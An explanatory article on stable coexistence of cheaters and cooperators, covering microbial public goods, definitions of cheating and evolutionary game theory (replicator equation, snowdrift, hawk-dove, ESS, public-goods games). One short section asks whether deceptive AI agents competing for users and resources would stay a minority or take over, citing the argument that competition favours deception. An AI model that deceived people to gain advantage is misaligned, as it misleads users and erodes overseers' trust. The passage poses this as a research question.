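# Stable coexistence of cheaters and cooperators in microbes, animals, humans and AI agents

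## Cheaters, cooperators and the ways a contest between them can end

Many organisms live partly on benefits that their neighbours use their own resources to produce. Bacteria release molecules that gather iron for every cell nearby, and worker ants collect food for young that are not their own. Biologists call an individual a cheater if it enjoys such a benefit without contributing its share. Cheaters may vanish within a few generations, crowd out the cooperators and cause the whole population to collapse, or live beside cooperators indefinitely. Evolutionary biologists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to work out when to expect each outcome.

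### Public goods

A public good is a benefit that takes effort or resources to produce and that others can use without contributing. Suppose ten households share a private road, and every 100 euros of repairs saves them 300 euros in damage to their cars, or 30 euros each. If all ten pay 100 euros, each ends up 200 euros better off. If only nine pay, all ten save 270 euros each. The nine that paid, the cooperators, end up 170 euros better off, while the household that didn't, the cheater, ends up 270 euros better off.

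Leeks, West and Ghoul (2021) give the general rule in *The evolution of cheating in viruses*. A group of N members multiplies each contribution by a factor M and divides the result equally, so a contributor gets back M/N of every unit it puts in. In the road example, M is 3 and N is 10. When M/N is below one, each member does best by contributing nothing, even if the group does best when everyone contributes. Larger groups make this worse because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what it puts in. The members don't have to reason this out, because if lineages differ in how much they contribute, natural selection favours whichever level leaves the most descendants.

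Yeast is the standard microbial example. Some wild strains secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits table sugar into glucose and fructose, which cells then take up. Other strains lack a working copy of the invertase gene, so they avoid the metabolic burden of making the enzyme but still eat the glucose and fructose (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010, *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*).

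A strain that does not make the public good is a non-producer. Calling it a cheater also implies that it gains a relative advantage by using what cooperators produce, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### When a non-producer is a cheater

Biologists define cooperation in different ways. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, argue that a trait is cooperative only if natural selection favours it at least partly because it benefits another individual. They give the counterexample of elephant dung, which feeds beetles, though elephants do not produce it for that purpose. Tarnita (2017) uses a looser definition, any costly behaviour that raises the fitness of others of the same species, but warns that the label can still mislead when biologists apply it to microbes.

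Ghoul, Griffin and West (2014), in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, proposed a formal definition of cheating, partly to answer critics who thought the word implied intent. In the version that Leeks and colleagues use, a trait is cheating if it benefits its carrier and harms a cooperator, and both effects arise because the carrier exploits the cooperation. They measure both effects in inclusive fitness, which is an individual's own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of its relatives. The definition allows for degrees, so a strain that makes half as much as its neighbours can be a partial cheat.

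Why relative success? Because natural selection compares. A cell may gain from the enzyme it secretes and still lose ground to a neighbour that gains as much and pays nothing, just as the paying households on the road came out ahead and yet behind the tenth. Microbiologists often measure this with a simple ratio. If a mutant's share of the population is x₁ at the start and x₂ at the end, its relative fitness is

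v = x₂(1 − x₁) / [x₁(1 − x₂)].

A value above one means the mutant gained ground. A mutant that goes from 10% to 20% has a relative fitness of 2.25.

Biologists still disagree about what counts as a cheat. Some require a cheat to descend from a cooperative lineage. By that definition, a bird that lays eggs in the nest of another pair of its own species is a cheat, but a cuckoo is only a parasite. Leeks and colleagues count both as cheats because their effects on fitness are similar.

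A more damaging dispute is over how many supposed cheaters meet any definition. In 2015 Emily Jones and colleagues reviewed research on mutualisms, which are partnerships between species. According to UC Santa Barbara, where the working group met, they found numerous reports of low-quality partners but little support for calling them cheaters. Jones counted behaviour as cheating only if it gave one partner an advantage and put the other at a disadvantage. Ghoul, Griffin and West require something similar, so the dispute is mostly about evidence. A partner that gives little may be in poor condition rather than cheating.

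For microbes the evidence is easier to get. Leeks and colleagues list three results that together identify a cheat:

- the non-producer grows worse than the producer when each grows alone;
- the non-producer outgrows the producer when the two grow together;
- the producer does worse in the mixture than it did alone.

A defective poliovirus that packages itself in the shell proteins of intact viruses passes all three.

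Many non-producers count as cheaters in one setting but not in another. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects lungs and wounds, secretes siderophores, molecules that bind iron and carry it to any cell with the right receptor. Harrison, McNally and colleagues (2017), in *Optimised chronic infection models demonstrate that siderophore ‘cheating’ in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found 36 published experiments on siderophore cheating. All but two used the same basic growth medium, which researchers had adjusted so that the bacteria needed siderophores to grow. Harrison and colleagues then grew siderophore mutants in imitations of infected lungs and wounds. Depending on the environment, the mutants cheated, were simply at a disadvantage, or did as well as the producers. Where siderophores are useless, a mutant saves little by not making them and gains nothing from those that other cells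 make.

The outcome also depends on which cooperator the cheater faces. *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports contests between two siderophore-producing strains and a non-producing mutant of each. Each mutant eliminated its own parent strain in all six replicate populations, but when the mutants faced the other producing strain, they disappeared from 11 of 12 populations.

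The past diets of two strains can affect whether a cheater has an advantage over a cooperator. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gathers into mounds when it starves, and some of the cells become spores. In *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024) mixed one part of a mutant that makes few or no spores alone with nine parts of a normal strain. After both had grown on rich food, the mutant turned a larger fraction of its cells into spores than the normal strain did. That advantage generally shrank or vanished when one or both had grown on poor food. Diet made no detectable difference to how many spores each strain produced by itself, so the effect came from the interaction between the strains.

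Researchers can rarely run such tests outside the laboratory, so they look for traces of cheating instead. Strains of *P. aeruginosa* that infect people with cystic fibrosis often stop making secreted products over the years. This could be cheating, but *Building the microbiome in health and disease* points out that the products may be worth making only early on, while the bacteria are remodelling the lung. *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation* reports that bacteria that had stopped making pyoverdine, a siderophore, kept the receptor for it only where producers were still present. If pyoverdine had become useless, the presence of producers should have made no difference, so cheating better explains the loss of this one product.

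### Four endings

Suppose a few true cheaters appear among cooperators. Their share of the population can go four ways.

Cheaters can die out when they seldom meet cooperators and so have nobody to exploit. West and Griffin describe experiments that start from a mixture of the two and vary relatedness, which is how much more likely interacting cells are to share a gene than two cells drawn at random. Experimenters can raise relatedness by starting each new culture from very few cells, so that neighbours are mostly copies of each other. Across experiments, cheaters disappear when relatedness is high and cooperators disappear when it is low.

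Cheaters can also persist at low levels because mutation keeps producing new ones. An animal's body grows from a single cell. Jahan, Larsen and colleagues explain in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* that a mutant cell that cheats inside such a body prospers for one generation, but its offspring then have to build bodies entirely from cheaters, and they do badly. Each lineage of cheaters therefore dies out, but others replace it. If mutation turns a fraction u of cooperators into cheaters each generation, and selection removes a fraction s of the cheaters, their share of the population settles near u/s. If u is one in a million and s is 10%, about one cell in 100,000 is a cheater.

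Cheaters can also hold a stable share of a population without being replenished by new mutants. When *P. aeruginosa* has only the milk protein casein to eat, it must secrete an enzyme to digest it, and it needs a working receptor called LasR to start making that enzyme. Mutants without a working LasR cannot grow alone on casein. In mixed cultures, they emerge within 100 generations and level off at 25% to 50% of the population, according to *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions*. Researchers suspect that the cooperators keep them at that level by policing, which means acting in some way that lowers the gain from cheating.

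The last possibility is takeover, in which cheaters replace cooperators entirely or almost entirely. Whether the population then collapses depends on how much it needed the public good. Schaal and colleagues note that spore cheaters in *M. xanthus* have spread fast enough to cause population crashes and even extinctions. By contrast, West and Griffin report that once *P. aeruginosa* in the lung stops producing siderophores, it steps up another system that takes iron from haem, the pigment in blood. This system appears to be less efficient than siderophores, but it benefits only the cell that uses it, so cheaters cannot exploit it.

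### Negative frequency dependence and mutual invasion

Two types can coexist at a stable share only if each does better when rare than when common, which biologists call negative frequency dependence. A rare cheater is surrounded by cooperators and can take plenty of the good they produce. As cheaters spread, cooperators together produce less of it and more individuals use it without contributing, so the advantage of cheating shrinks.

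For a stable mixture, cheaters' relative fitness must fall below one as they become more common. If it only falls from 3 when they are rare to 1.2 when they are common, cheaters still take over, but more slowly towards the end. If it does fall below one, the mixture settles at the share where relative fitness equals one and returns there after a small disturbance in either direction. The simplest model with this property is the snowdrift game, in which the best reply is the opposite of what the other player does. Harrison and colleagues noticed that in many of the studies that varied the starting share, siderophore mutants cheated only if they began at 10% or less. That looks like such a crossing point, though a few studies found cheating from very high starting shares.

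Ecologists' standard test for coexistence is to measure the invasion growth rate, which *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* defines as a species' average growth rate per individual when it is rare and the rest of the community is at a steady state. The test also works for two types within a species. An experimenter puts a few cheaters into a population of cooperators, and a few cooperators into a population of cheaters, and sees whether the rare type increases in each case.

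| Do rare cheaters increase? | Do rare cooperators increase? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stable coexistence |
| Yes | No | Takeover by cheaters |
| No | Yes | Cheaters die out |
| No | No | Whichever type starts out common wins |

*Permanence via invasion graphs* traces the mutual-invasion condition in the first row to work on two competing species by Robert MacArthur, Richard Levins and others. Two types can sometimes coexist even though one of them fails this test, as *Adaptive and variable intraguild predators facilitate local coexistence in an intraguild predation* notes for competing species. Cheaters that cannot live alone, such as the LasR mutants on casein, never form a steady population for cooperators to invade, so the experimenter has to start with a mixture in which cooperators are scarce and see whether the cooperators' share rises.

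A single count of cheaters and cooperators cannot show whether their coexistence is stable. If 30% of the cells in a soil sample make no siderophore, these non-producers may have stayed at 30% for a thousand generations. They may also have risen from 5% last month and be heading for 100%, or they may be dying out, or drifting in from a neighbouring patch where iron is plentiful. They may not even be cheaters. West and Griffin point out that in *Bacillus subtilis* some cells make protein-digesting enzymes and others do not, as a division of labour among cooperating cells. To show that a mixture is stable, researchers have to disturb it and see it return to its earlier proportions, or start several populations with different shares of non-producers and see them converge.

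### Free riding and deception

Ghoul, Griffin and West classify cheats by four distinctions, one of which is whether the cheat deceives. A yeast cell that makes no invertase free-rides without deceiving its neighbours, because it sends no signal and they would secrete the same enzyme whatever it did. Other cheats depend on being mistaken for something else. Many cuckoos, for example, lay eggs that resemble the host's own, and the host raises the chick because it fails to tell the difference.

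Some male bluegill sunfish use both kinds of cheating during their lives. Most of the work of breeding falls to males that wait until the age of seven, then build nests, attract females and guard the young. Other males, called cuckolders, mature at two and do none of this work. Gross and Charnov, in *Alternative male life histories in bluegill sunfish*, describe how cuckolders start by sneaking into spawnings and later gain access by behaving like females. A sneaker only has to be quick, but a female mimic needs the nesting male to respond to it as he would to a female. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, bases the definition of deception on this relation, in which a sender strategically exploits a receiver.

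Different things could keep free riders and deceivers rare. Free riders gain less when too few others produce the good. Deceivers gain less when receivers stop responding to the signal, which can happen while the good is still abundant. But receivers may keep responding if honest signals are so valuable that they would lose more by ignoring them than by sometimes being deceived.

### The question about AI agents

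Suppose many AI agents compete for users, money or computing time, and people copy the ones that do well. Some of these agents are deceptive, meaning they gain by causing others to hold false beliefs. Are the deceptive agents more likely to remain a lasting minority or to take over? The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will favour agents that deceive, but a type that selection favours while it is rare could end up either way.

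Some kinds of evidence bear on this question more directly than others. Mathematical models show which assumptions lead to which ending, but not whether those assumptions hold. Microbiologists can set the starting shares of cheaters and cooperators and follow the mixture for hundreds of generations, so their experiments are the best evidence on stability, but the cheaters in them are mostly free riders. Counts from wild populations show whether mixtures exist outside the laboratory. Studies of animal mating tactics include real deception. Public-goods experiments with people show how cooperators react when they notice free riders, but they last only an hour or so and involve no inheritance. Experiments on AI agents are closest to the question, but the experimenter has usually chosen the game and the payoffs.

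## How natural selection can hold two strategies in balance

Cheaters can do well when rare and badly when common only if payoffs depend on whom an individual meets. Evolutionary game theory describes such cases, using "strategy" for whatever an individual does, even if it cannot choose, and "payoff" for a gain or loss in reproduction. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out that the theory suits animals better than people in one way. An economist analysing a human quarrel has to put a money value on a broken arm, whereas a biologist can value an animal's food, wounds and wasted time by their effect on reproduction.

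### From payoffs to shares

Suppose individuals meet in pairs at random, and each of them either always cooperates or always cheats. There are four possible payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | R | S |
| Cheater earns | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. If a share x of the population cooperates, each individual has a chance x of meeting a cooperator and a chance 1 − x of meeting a cheater. On average, then,

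payoff of cooperators = xR + (1 − x)S,

payoff of cheaters = xT + (1 − x)P.

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, turned payoffs like these into a rule for how the shares change. They let the number of individuals of each type grow exponentially, at a rate equal to that type's payoff. A type's share of the population then grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population average. Biologists now call this rule the replicator equation. With only two types it becomes

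dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of cooperators − payoff of cheaters),

where dx/dt is the rate at which the share of cooperators changes. The factor x(1 − x) is small when either type is rare, so even a very successful newcomer spreads slowly at first. Whether cooperators gain or lose ground depends only on the difference in the last bracket. Putting in the two average payoffs gives

difference = (S − P) − x[(S − P) + (T − R)],

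which is zero when the share of cooperators is

x* = (S − P) / (S − P + T − R).

A rare cheater meets almost only cooperators, so its advantage over them is T − R. A rare cooperator meets almost only cheaters, so its advantage over them is S − P. If both numbers are positive, each type can invade the other, and x* lies between zero and one. Cooperators then have the higher payoff and increase when their frequency is below x*, and they have the lower payoff and decrease when it is above x*, so the mixture is stable. At x*, the ratio of cheaters to cooperators is (T − R)/(S − P).

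### Four games

The order of the four payoffs is enough to predict the outcome. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) uses the traditional names for the games.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Takeover by cheaters |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | Stable coexistence |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Depends on the starting shares |
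| Harmony game | R > T > S > P | Cheaters die out |

*Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up an amount c to provide its partner with a larger benefit b. Two cooperators earn b − c each. A cheater that meets a cooperator earns b and leaves its partner with −c, and two cheaters earn nothing. A player therefore earns c more by cheating, whoever its partner is, so the cheaters' lead is c whether they are rare or make up 99% of the population.

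As cheaters spread in this game, both cheaters and cooperators earn less because they meet fewer cooperators. Their payoffs fall by the same amount, so cheaters keep the same advantage. With b = 4 and c = 2, the average payoff falls from 2 when everyone cooperates to zero when everyone cheats, and selection never favours cooperators. A drop in cheaters' payoff can prevent a takeover only if cheaters lose more than cooperators do.

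The stag hunt has two stable extremes, one where everyone hunts stags and one where everyone hunts hares. Suppose two hunters who wait for a stag together earn 4 each, while one who waits alone earns nothing. Hunting hares pays 3 if the partner waits for a stag and 2 if the partner also hunts hares. Here x* is 2/3, but the population moves away from it. Stag hunting takes over if more than two thirds of the population hunt stags and disappears if fewer do. A few hare hunters therefore can't invade a population of stag hunters, but a sudden arrival of many could make stag hunting disappear.

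### The snowdrift game

Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. If either shovels, both get home, which is worth b to each of them. Clearing the road takes effort c, which they split if both shovel. Each driver's payoff is R = b − c/2 if both shovel, S = b − c for shovelling alone, T = b for staying in the car while the other shovels, and P = 0 if neither shovels. As long as b exceeds c, each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.

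Cooperation survives in the snowdrift game because a driver who shovels alone still gets home. EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of online tutorials, compares this driver to a yeast cell that secretes an enzyme to get food it needs itself.

The general formula gives

x* = (b − c) / (b − c/2),

so the cheaters' share is c/(2b − c). With b = 4 and c = 2, a third of the population cheats. If cheaters fall to 10%, they earn 3.6 on average while cooperators earn 2.9, so cheaters spread. If they rise to 50%, they earn 2 while cooperators earn 2.5, and they decline. When the cost rises to c = 3, cheaters settle at 60%.

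Cheaters are a minority only if c/(2b − c) is less than one half, which means c must be less than two thirds of b. With b = 4, c must be below about 2.67. As the cost rises past this threshold, the stable share of cheaters grows, reaching 100% at c = b. Doebeli and Hauert note that between c = b and c = 2b, the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. The same game can therefore produce either a lasting minority of cheaters or a takeover, depending on the cost, with no sudden jump between them.

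Stable coexistence also leaves everyone worse off than full cooperation would. In the balanced mixture, both types earn b times x*. With b = 4 and c = 2, that is about 2.67, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated. With c = 3, the figures are 1.6 and 2.5. For any cost in this range, the shortfall is c²/(4b − 2c). Selection still keeps the population at this mixture because the first cheater in a population of cooperators would earn b, more than anyone else.

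### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The replicator equation follows a population through time. Biologists had first asked a simpler question, which was whether a different strategy can spread when nearly everyone uses the same one. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked this about fighting. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack a rival that turns its unprotected side. The usual explanation was that deadly fights would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether restraint could benefit the individual.

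They called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative could do better. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to an individual that plays I against one that plays J. Then I is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative J either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

When J is rare, both types nearly always meet I, so the first condition means that J does worse than I. The second condition applies when J does as well against I as I does against itself. J's share can then drift upwards by chance until J players begin to meet each other, at which point I must do better against J than J does against itself.

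Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five strategies. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. A Hawk always attacked dangerously, and a Mouse fled from any dangerous attack. A Bully attacked but gave way to an opponent that kept fighting back. A Retaliator fought harmlessly unless attacked, and a Prober-Retaliator did the same but occasionally tried an attack. Hawks averaged −19.5 points against each other, while a Mouse among Hawks averaged 19.5, so Hawk was not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

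Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an evolutionarily stable strategy. By their second condition for stability it only comes close, because Mice and Retaliators earn 29 whether they meet their own type or each other. The payoffs therefore don't prevent Mice from becoming more common by chance, and Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice pass 7%, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type.

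Their figures also show that a mixture can be stable against changes in its own shares and still be invaded by a third type. If Hawks and Mice were the only types, they would be in a snowdrift game, and the formula for x* would give a stable mixture of 43% Mice and 57% Hawks, all earning about 24. A Bully that entered this mixture would earn about 37 and spread.

The same paper contains an early argument about deception. Since the best reply to a Hawk is to flee, an animal could gain by faking uncontrollable rage. If most animals did this, selection would favour those that partly discounted the display and called the bluff. Bluffers would then lose some of the advantage they had when rare.

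### Hawks and doves

Later writers reduced the five strategies to two. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and a dove retreats if its opponent escalates. Let V be the value of the prize and W the harm from a wound. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and is wounded half the time, so each gets (V − W)/2 on average. A hawk gets V against a dove, which gets nothing. Two doves share the prize, so each gets V/2.

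If a share h of the population are hawks, hawks and doves earn the same when

h(V − W)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2,

which gives h = V/W. If a wound costs twice what the prize is worth, half the population are hawks. If doves count as the cooperators, this has the same order of payoffs as the snowdrift game whenever W exceeds V. If the prize is worth more than a wound costs, the order becomes that of the prisoner's dilemma, and hawks take over. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Evolutionarily stable strategy* works through both cases and notes that at least one ESS always exists in this game.

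An individual could also play hawk in a fraction V/W of its contests, chosen at random, and dove in the rest. This strategy is a mixed ESS, but it passes the test only through the second condition, because hawks, doves and every mixture of the two earn the same against it. If V = 2 and W = 4, the mixed strategist plays hawk half the time, and neither pure type can establish itself in a population of mixed strategists. Against a pure hawk, the mixed strategist loses 0.5 on average, whereas another hawk loses 1. Against a pure dove, it earns 1.5 on average, whereas another dove earns only 1.

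### Mixed strategies and polymorphisms

When half of all contestants escalate, every animal may be escalating half the time, or half the animals may be hawks that always escalate. The second case is a polymorphism, a population of distinct types. Maynard Smith accepted either as a stable outcome, and Taylor and Jonker treated them as the same in their mathematics.

The difference affects whether removing cheaters reduces cheating. Suppose 30% of the acts in a population are cheating. If 30% of individuals are full-time cheaters, removing them would leave only cooperators, at least until new cheaters arrived and spread back to their old share. If everyone cheats 30% of the time, removing those caught on a given day would leave others who cheat just as often.

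Selection may also separate the two cases. Martins and Vicente (2007), in *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies*, showed that in games with stable coexistence, even slight noise in reproduction lets mixed strategists invade a polymorphism. The hawk-dove payoffs suggest why. When the share of hawks is h, an individual that plays hawk with probability V/W earns more than the average of the pure types by

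(W/2)(V/W − h)².

The mixed strategists' advantage is zero when the share of hawks, h, is exactly V/W and positive otherwise, so any chance fluctuation away from V/W helps them slightly.

This argument applies only if one individual can use both strategies. Male bluegills can't, because sneakers and nest builders mature at different ages. When strategies need different bodies or life histories, a polymorphism can persist because no individual can mix them.

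### Why everyone in a stable mixture earns the same

Tim Bishop and Chris Cannings proved in 1978 that all the strategies in a mixed ESS get the same payoff against it. If hawks did better than doves against the mixture, an individual that played hawk slightly more often would do better than one that kept to the mixture, and the first ESS condition would fail. Payoffs are also equal in a polymorphism at rest under the replicator equation, because if one type got more than another, their shares would still be changing. Bishop and Cannings also showed that no strategy in the mixture can be an ESS by itself. In the snowdrift game, for example, cooperators and cheaters can each invade a population of the other.

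Setting the two strategies' payoffs equal gives their proportions in a stable mixture, as in the hawk-dove calculation. But equal payoffs also make cheaters harder to identify. Once a mixture has settled, cheaters no longer outgrow producers, so they would fail one of the three tests that Leeks and colleagues use. An experimenter would have to lower the cheaters' share to see their advantage.

The rule also holds when there are infinitely many strategies. Maynard Smith analysed contests in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. The one prepared to wait longer wins a prize worth V, and both lose more fitness the longer the contest lasts. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival could do better by waiting slightly longer or, if the fixed time is very long, by giving up at once. The ESS is to choose a time at random, so that the chance of still displaying when the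 loss reaches m is e^(−m/V). About 37% of contestants are therefore prepared to lose as much fitness as the prize is worth. Every waiting time has the same average payoff against this mixture, and that payoff is zero because the animals lose as much fitness in the contest, on average, as they gain from the prize.

### When an ESS is stable over time

The definition of an ESS compares payoffs but doesn't describe how strategies' shares change. Taylor and Jonker showed that, under a mild technical condition, a population close to an ESS moves back towards it under the replicator equation. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, proved this without the condition. Their proof tracks the product of all the strategies' current shares, each raised to the power of that strategy's share at the ESS. In the snowdrift game with b = 4 and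 c = 2, this product is x^(2/3) × (1 − x)^(1/3). The product is highest at the ESS and keeps rising as a nearby population changes, so the population has to approach the ESS.

With two strategies, the reverse is also true, so a stable mixture is always an ESS, but with three it may not be. Taylor and Jonker give an example in which a group of invaders, made up of two types in a particular ratio, earns more on average than the residents, so the residents' mixture is not an ESS. But one of the invading types earns much more than the other, so the ratio between them changes and the group loses its advantage. The shares then spiral back to the original mixture. The invaders could have kept their lead only if the more successful type had passed some of its gains to the other. An ESS is safe even from groups that share gains in this way, while stability under the replicator equation protects only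 against types that each reproduce according to their own earnings.

Taylor and Jonker's proof also assumes that the population changes continuously. If all individuals instead reproduce at once, in separate generations, a population with three strategies can overshoot its ESS each generation and move away from it.

### Three strategies can cycle

Under the replicator equation, the shares of two types can't cycle. In a cycle, the share of cooperators would have to pass through the same value while rising and while falling, but the equation allows only one direction of change at each value. With three types, cycles are possible.

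In rock-paper-scissors, paper spreads when rock is common, scissors spread when paper is common, and rock then spreads again. Suppose a win earns w, a loss costs l and a draw earns nothing. All three strategies earn the same when each has a third of the population, whatever w and l are. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, set out the conditions under which the population gets there, based on work by E. C. Zeeman:

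- if w is greater than l, the shares spiral inwards and settle at one third each;
- if w equals l, they repeat the same cycle for ever, and the size of the cycle depends on where they started;
- if w is less than l, they spiral outwards, and each type in turn comes closer to having the whole population.

In the last case, a real population would eventually lose one type by chance when that type became very rare. If scissors disappeared, paper would beat rock and take over. In the second case, each type averages exactly one third of the population over a full cycle, even though the proportions keep changing. Researchers who averaged many counts could mistake the cycle for a stable mixture.

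Maynard Smith reported a computer simulation of another three-strategy game with no ESS, in which the shares also cycled without settling. At the time, every game he considered a model of a real biological process had at least one ESS. Biologists have since found lizards whose mating tactics cycle similarly.

### What the theory assumes

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance doesn't matter. In a population of 30, a type with a stable share of 10% has only three members, and one bad season could kill them all. In the equation, a share of zero stays at zero, so a lost type can return only through mutation or immigration. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) covers small populations with separate models in which reproduction is partly random.

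The equation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. EvoLudo simulates individuals on a grid who play only with their neighbours and compete with them for space. In the prisoner's dilemma, this helps cooperators if the cost of cooperating is low enough, because they form compact clusters and mostly meet each other. In the snowdrift game, it usually leaves fewer cooperators than random mixing does, and at high costs they die out. The best strategy in that game is the opposite of what the neighbours do, so cooperators end up in thin threads with cheaters on both sides. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, also found that spatial structure often harms cooperation in snowdrift games.

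A third assumption, made by Taylor and Jonker, is that individuals keep one strategy for life and pass it on to their offspring. This is a fair description of microbes that divide in two, but sexual reproduction can reshuffle the genes behind a strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the same equation also applies without genetic inheritance, when individuals occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen other and copy its strategy if it is doing better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. If individuals instead choose the best reply to the current population, two-strategy games still end in the same ways, except that a strategy nobody is using can reappear.

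For the mixture to last, all the individuals must also belong to one population and play the same role. Suppose the hawks and doves in one population meet only those in another. If the first population becomes slightly more hawkish, the second does better by becoming more dovish, which in turn favours even more hawks in the first. The mixture breaks down until one population is all hawks and the other all doves. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports an experiment in which people played a hawk-dove game continuously for 120 seconds at a time, earning payoffs as they went. Their behaviour came close to the predicted mixture when they were matched within a single group, but moved clearly towards a split between hawks and doves when the same people were matched across two groups. The result supports the predicted balance, but it does not test whether natural selection would maintain it,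 because the players were adjusting their behaviour rather than reproducing.

Maynard Smith found that a visible difference between two contestants can have a similar effect within one population. If the first to arrive at a territory always persists and the latecomer always retreats, no strategy that ignores the order of arrival can invade, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight.

The replicator equation tracks each type's share of the population but not the population's size. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's payoff doesn't change the equation, so it gives the same result for a takeover by cheaters that ends in extinction as for one that does little harm. In the two-player games, each type's average payoff also changes linearly with the share of cooperators, so there is at most one balance point between all cheaters and all cooperators. When larger groups share a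 good, the relationship can be nonlinear, and there may be more than one balance point.

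## What sets the share of cheaters when many share one good

When many individuals share one good, the share of cheaters depends mainly on how the benefit grows with the number of contributors. If every contribution adds the same amount, cheaters usually take over. If the first few contributions add the most, cheaters and cooperators can coexist stably, in proportions that depend on the size of the group, how much cooperators keep for themselves and who their neighbours are.

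### When every contribution adds the same amount

The ten households on the private road are playing a linear public-goods game, because a household that pays 100 euros gets 30 euros back from that payment, no matter how many others pay.

Suppose a large population keeps forming random groups of ten that play this game. When 1% of individuals cheat, cheaters gain about 267 euros on average and cooperators about 197. When 99% cheat, cheaters gain about 3 euros and cooperators lose about 67. The gap is 70 euros in both cases. With M as the multiplier and N as the group size, as before, a contribution that costs c gives cheaters a lead of

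c − Mc/N

at every frequency. As long as M is smaller than N, they take over.

In *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, Archetti and Scheuring (2011) argue that biologists have relied too heavily on this game. They knew of no linear public goods except those researchers had created for behavioural experiments. The benefit from an enzyme, for example, generally levels off as its concentration rises.

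Even in the linear game, cooperators can survive if groups shrink when cheaters spread. With M = 3, a contributor in a group of two gets back 1.5 times what it puts in, so it gains by contributing. If cheaters reduce the population until groups average fewer than three members, cooperators do better and the population recovers, which makes groups larger and favours cheaters again. This works only if the population can shrink without dying out. Archetti and Scheuring describe a model in which the two types coexist this way, with an average group size equal to M.

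### Benefits that level off

A starving yeast cell gains a lot from the first sugar it gets and little from more once it is full. *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) models this by making each contribution worth a fixed fraction w of the one before. The first cooperator in a group of N produces a benefit b, so each member gets b/N. The second adds wb/N to each member's share, the third adds w²b/N, and so on.

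Take a group of ten in which contributing costs 1, the first contribution gives each member 2, and w is 0.8. The next contributions give each member 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. An individual therefore gains by contributing if up to three others do, and loses if four or more do. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average value to a cooperator of its own contribution is

(b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N−1).

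The mixture settles where this equals the cost c, which gives

x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − w).

In the example, 37% cooperate and 63% cheat.

As in the two-player games, the outcome depends only on whether each type can invade the other. Cooperators can invade if the first contributor in a group gets back more than it puts in, and cheaters can invade if the last contributor gets back less. If neither type can invade, which is possible only when w is greater than one, the outcome depends on the starting shares.

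Larger groups have a larger share of cheaters. Suppose the first contribution gives each member a benefit of 2, whatever the group's size. Groups of up to four then contain only cooperators, while the stable share of cheaters is 20% in groups of five, 63% in groups of ten and 93% in groups of 50. The average number of cooperators per group falls only from 4.0 in groups of five to 3.5 in groups of 50, because once a few members contribute, it isn't worthwhile for another to do so. If members instead divide a fixed benefit of 20, each gets less from the first contribution as the group grows, and groups of 20 or more end up with only cheaters.

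Larger groups do not always favour cheaters. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) modelled games in which contributions can reinforce one another. Cooperation increased with group size, then decreased, then increased again in very large groups.

These models start with individuals that either contribute a fixed amount or contribute nothing. Doebeli and Hauert describe how such a division can arise when everyone starts out alike. In their model, contributions vary continuously and mutate slightly in each generation. For some cost and benefit curves, the population first evolves towards a medium contribution and then splits into one lineage that contributes a lot and another that contributes little or nothing. They call this the tragedy of the commune.

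### The volunteer's dilemma

Sometimes one contribution is enough and any others are wasted. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) described this case as a social trap, and *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applied it to animals that see a predator approaching. If at least one animal gives the alarm, all N animals gain b. Each animal that gives the alarm also loses c, perhaps because calling attracts the predator's attention.

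A volunteer always gets b − c. An animal that stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 animals are silent too. If each animal stays silent with probability q, the two choices pay the same when

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)),

so

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

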